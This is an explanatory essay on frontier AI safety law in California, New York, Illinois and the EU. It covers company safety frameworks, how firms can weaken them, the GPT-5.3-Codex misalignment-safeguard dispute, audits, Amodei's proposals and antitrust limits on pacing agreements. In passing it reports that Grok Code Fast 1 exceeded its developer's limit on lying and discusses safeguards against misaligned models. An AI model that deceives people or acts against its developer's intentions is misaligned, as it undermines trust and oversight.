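No law required Anthropic to delay its training, and its rivals have no legal duty to do the same. A safety floor is a minimum standard that binds every developer, normally set by law. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all begun to set one, largely by requiring what the leading companies already did voluntarily.

Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, argues that a race to the top still needs minimum standards. He accepts that competition improves some kinds of safety. Customers complain when a model is untrustworthy, and once one company fixes the fault, its rivals have to fix it too. But that pressure does not guarantee that every relevant developer will adopt good enough practices. Adler's example is Meta, which took 17 months to follow Anthropic's first framework with its own.

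His argument matters most where one careless developer is enough to cause a disaster. An unreliable chatbot mostly harms the customers of the company that sells it, but a model that helps people make biological weapons could harm anyone, however careful the other developers are. His argument does not establish how strict the legal minimum should be, and a minimum that every company already meets would change little.

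### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies most fully to large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

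The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat most of this text. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sees the three laws as an emerging national standard.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed or published | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, later amended | 6 July 2026 | Code published 10 July 2025 |
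| Framework duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | August 2025 |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Revenue threshold | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
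| Annual audit of compliance | No | No | From 2028 | No |

In all three states, a developer must report within 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks. They can show that they are doing so by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which is voluntary, though companies that stay out must still obey the Act. Signatories promise to write and follow a safety framework. Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

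### What legislators took from the companies

SB 53 builds on existing company frameworks, as its findings acknowledge. They state that the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough. New York's findings are almost identical.

California requires frameworks to cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, security for model weights, internal governance and updates. Most companies' frameworks already covered these. The list omits conditions for halting development and full elicitation of a model's abilities, the two elements that METR found in the fewest frameworks. The law therefore made common practices compulsory without adding some that competition had failed to spread.

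Few companies had followed Anthropic in writing protection for employees who report breaches into their frameworks, so on this point some laws go further than most frameworks did. SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to provide an anonymous reporting channel and bans retaliation against employees who report serious dangers, although it protects only staff whose work deals with the risk of critical safety incidents. Illinois has similar rules. New York has none, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

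The laws also accept a system card as the required report if it is published no later than the model. This rule would have affected launches such as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, where Google defended a late model card by calling the first version experimental. SB 53 counts a model as deployed once it is available to outsiders other than those mainly developing or testing it, so calling a model experimental would not exempt it if it was above the computing threshold. The law is weaker on upgrades such as Google's Deep Think, because each company decides whether a change is big enough to need a new report, using the process described in its own framework.

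On marginal risk, the three state laws also let a company disregard the danger of information its model gives out if people can already get much the same information elsewhere, but not if the other source is another AI model of this kind. Anthropic's 2023 policy contained a similar restriction. However, none of the states forbids a competitor clause in a framework.

### How a company can lower its own standard

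According to an analysis for the California Legislature, SB 53 sets no particular standards for developers' disclosures. Developers must explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company writes its own thresholds and safeguards, and the law then requires it to follow them.

A developer can also rewrite its own framework. California, New York and Illinois all require a developer to review its framework every year and, if it makes a material change, to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The developer does not need anyone's permission, and the new version may be weaker. On a literal reading of these laws, a developer could even release a model under the weaker rules before publishing them.

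Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded the limit on lying in xAI's own framework. If SB 53 had been in force, xAI could have held the model back, or released it and risked a fine of up to $1 million. It could also have changed the framework to exempt coding models, published a reason for the change and released the model lawfully.

The law still makes it harder to abandon a promise quietly. A company can be fined for ignoring a strict rule it keeps on its website, or for making a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The public also learns when a company lowers a standard and what reason it gives. But a detailed promise now carries legal risk that a vague one does not, so a cautious lawyer would advise the company to promise less.

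Gallagher argues that Anthropic has already responded in this way. She describes its Frontier Compliance Framework as much thinner than its Responsible Scaling Policy and as lacking binding safeguards. The Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary, so Anthropic can change it without changing its legal duties, although the company could still be fined for a misleading statement about following the policy.

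Europe gives companies less discretion over their frameworks. Signatories to the Code must record how and why they changed a framework and give the new version to the EU's AI Office, which can judge whether it is adequate. New York could move in the same direction because its law creates a state office that can make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It is uncertain how far those rules could raise the required standard.

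### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent dispute arose five weeks after SB 53 took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classified as High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, Gallagher's group, alleged that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, the danger that the model would act against its developer's intentions. OpenAI said in its safety report that it was activating the safeguards linked to the classification, but acknowledged on page 29 that these might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

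OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the company had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods. It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex could, but said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Mowshowitz and Adler both examined the wording and concluded it was not ambiguous.

OpenAI's admission about testing weakens its defence. If the company cannot reliably measure long-range autonomy, the lack of evidence for it is a poor reason to leave out a safeguard. But a company may honestly discover that it drafted a rule badly, and long-range autonomy is relevant to how much damage a misaligned model could do.

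Under SB 53, a company accused of making a misleading statement about its compliance can defend itself by showing that it spoke in good faith and that the statement was reasonable. It has no such defence if it is accused of failing to follow its framework, so a court would have to decide what the framework required. In OpenAI's case, the court might first have to decide which document counted, because the company also has a separate framework for legal compliance.

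Only California's Attorney General can bring such a case, and it is unclear whether the office has investigated the release. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle a dispute of this kind before a model goes on sale. California can recover at most $1 million for one violation, which a company with yearly revenue of $20 billion, roughly Anthropic's rate when Gallagher wrote, takes in every 26 minutes. The European maximum for the same company would be $600 million. The embarrassment of losing in court might deter a company more than California's fine, particularly if recruits and customers care about the result.

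### Who should check, and against what

Illinois has gone furthest in checking whether developers comply. From 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor each year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report any material departure from the law's requirements, including the requirement that the developer follow its own framework. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions.

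An audit of this kind would help with a case like GPT-5.3-Codex, though only after the release. It would do little to fix a framework with weak requirements, because the auditor checks whether the company followed its rules, not whether the rules were adequate. Gallagher expects Anthropic would pass an audit against its compliance framework because she thinks the company designed it to be easy to satisfy.

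She would prefer an arrangement like the one for company accounts in the United States, where an expert non-profit body writes the standards and a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. She also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark for the government to decide what results it wants and license competing private bodies to work out the technical methods. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, defends the lack of detail in SB 53, arguing that the technology is changing too fast for officials to define the best standards. His objection applies more to a fixed list of tests in a statute than to an expert body that can revise its standards every few months.

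### Amodei's five principles

In November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation. The table compares them with the state laws, using summaries of the principles from La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

| Principle | Amodei's proposal | The three state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Required before training and internal use, as well as before release | Published by the time of release, with regular summaries on internal use |
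| Testing and auditing | By government agencies or testers they license, with government power to block a dangerous model | Illinois requires audits, but no state can block a model because of its risks |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with access like an employee's | Not required |
| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build its successor | None |
| Pacing the frontier | Regulators may block training or release above set capability thresholds if safeguards do not match | Each company sets its own thresholds and safeguards |

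The government's power to block models is the biggest change, because a company could no longer avoid a standard by rewriting its own framework. The last principle resembles the pause commitment Anthropic gave up in February. Anthropic would not promise to stop while its rivals continued, but Amodei now asks for a law that could stop Anthropic and its rivals. The proposed wait is more than four times as long as the 14 days Anthropic adopted on its own. One would expect both differences if competition limits how much caution a company will accept alone.

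Amodei also wants a federal law to serve mainly as a minimum standard, so that states could go further in most areas. He thinks compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points, and adds that liability is not enough by itself.

Others think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. They disagree with Amodei about whether anyone can build such AI safely, so a longer waiting period would not satisfy them.

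### Whether the rules protect large companies

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry shapes the rules to suit itself. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing it through fear-mongering and of harming start-ups. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, made a related objection to Amodei's November essay. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that rules for companies that can afford large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and shut others out. He also objected that Amodei discussed controlling AI at length but not controlling officials with the power to switch it off.

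The revenue threshold partly addresses this, because a start-up with revenue below $500 million does not have to write a framework in any of the three states. Amodei made this point in reply to Sacks in 2025 and added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. But the exemption ends when a start-up grows into a serious rival. If compliance cost $5 million a year, that would be about 1% of revenue for a company just above the threshold and 0.025% for one with $20 billion. For now, companies mostly have to write and publish documents, so the burden is probably modest. A licensing system with power to block training could be a much greater obstacle to newcomers.

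A Hot Air column alleges that the auditors and institutions Amodei's plan relies on have close ties to Anthropic, its investors and the effective altruism movement, which has long funded work on AI risk. Conflicts of interest are a real risk in a small field where people often move between companies and evaluators, but the column goes too far in describing all these institutions as directly controlled by Anthropic and its circle. Illinois's ban on financial interests would exclude some conflicted auditors, and auditors there must disclose other conflicts, though friendships and shared beliefs are harder to regulate.

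In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) shares the suspicion but wants stronger public control. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when it called for a slower pace. He sees a company's self-interest as a reason for someone else to write the rules, and doubts that the industry should police itself.

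The German carmakers that supported strict emission limits show that a company can profit from a rule that also benefits the public. Anthropic already meets most of what SB 53 requires, so it has less to do to comply than a rival starting from nothing. This gives Anthropic a selfish reason to support the law, but does not make the law bad.

### How companies lobbied

Large developers were divided over these laws, though one would expect them to support laws that mainly protected them. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Amodei publicly opposed a federal attempt in 2025 to block state AI laws without replacing them. In August 2025 OpenAI asked California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. California accepted a much narrower version, in which federal rules can replace only its requirements for incident reports.

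New York's legislature passed a stricter bill than the one Governor Kathy Hochul signed. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that Hochul reduced developers' duties after pressure from the technology industry, and that the result closely follows California's law. Companies that had accepted one state's standard could thus propose it to the next state instead of a stricter one, so a minimum standard can spread between states while making a higher one harder to adopt.

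Illinois considered two very different bills in 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February, would have protected developers from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, if they wrote and published their own safety protocol and a transparency report. A company could also have qualified for this protection by accepting European requirements or signing a suitable federal agreement, much as OpenAI had suggested in California.

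SB 315 contains no such protection. It passed the Illinois House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Senator Bill Cunningham, who had introduced the liability bill, became one of its chief co-sponsors. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the governor signed SB 315 despite the Trump administration's opposition to state AI laws.

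That opposition is the main threat to the state laws. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. Congress could therefore remove the minimum requirements in the US without replacing them. The White House accord of September would not fill the gap, because it is voluntary.

### Whether rivals may agree on safety

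Companies could try to set a minimum safety standard themselves by agreeing to slow down together, but competition law makes some such agreements risky. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. European law has a similar ban, with an exception for agreements whose benefits consumers share.

Good intentions are not a sufficient defence under antitrust law. American engineers once had a professional rule against competing on price, which they defended by arguing that cheap work could produce dangerous buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself threatened public safety. AI companies would be making much the same argument if they defended a pact to delay new models by saying that competition makes them careless.

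An agreement among all the leading companies on how fast safety should improve also calls for caution, because it can hold standards down as well as raise them, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which is happening. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the leading American carmakers of conspiring to delay the development and installation of pollution controls, and they settled the case that year.

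Companies take on less legal risk when they publish safety techniques, do joint research, test each other's models or agree on a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, because none of this need limit what they sell or when. Agreeing on a release date or a ceiling on computing power would be riskier. OpenAI's proposal of November 2026, that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, could also create legal risk, since it would restrict how good a product each company could offer. No court is known to have ruled on such an agreement.

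A company is still free to slow down on its own and to announce that it has done so. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that two firms could both limit their pace this way without a contract, by watching each other. American courts do not normally treat parallel conduct by rivals as illegal without evidence of an agreement, but a public offer to slow down if a rival does the same might be used as such evidence.

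A law that sets the pace for every company avoids most of this antitrust difficulty. Companies that obey a waiting period set by law have not agreed with one another to restrict trade, and American law generally allows them to lobby together for such a law. Congress could also let companies make specified safety agreements under government supervision.
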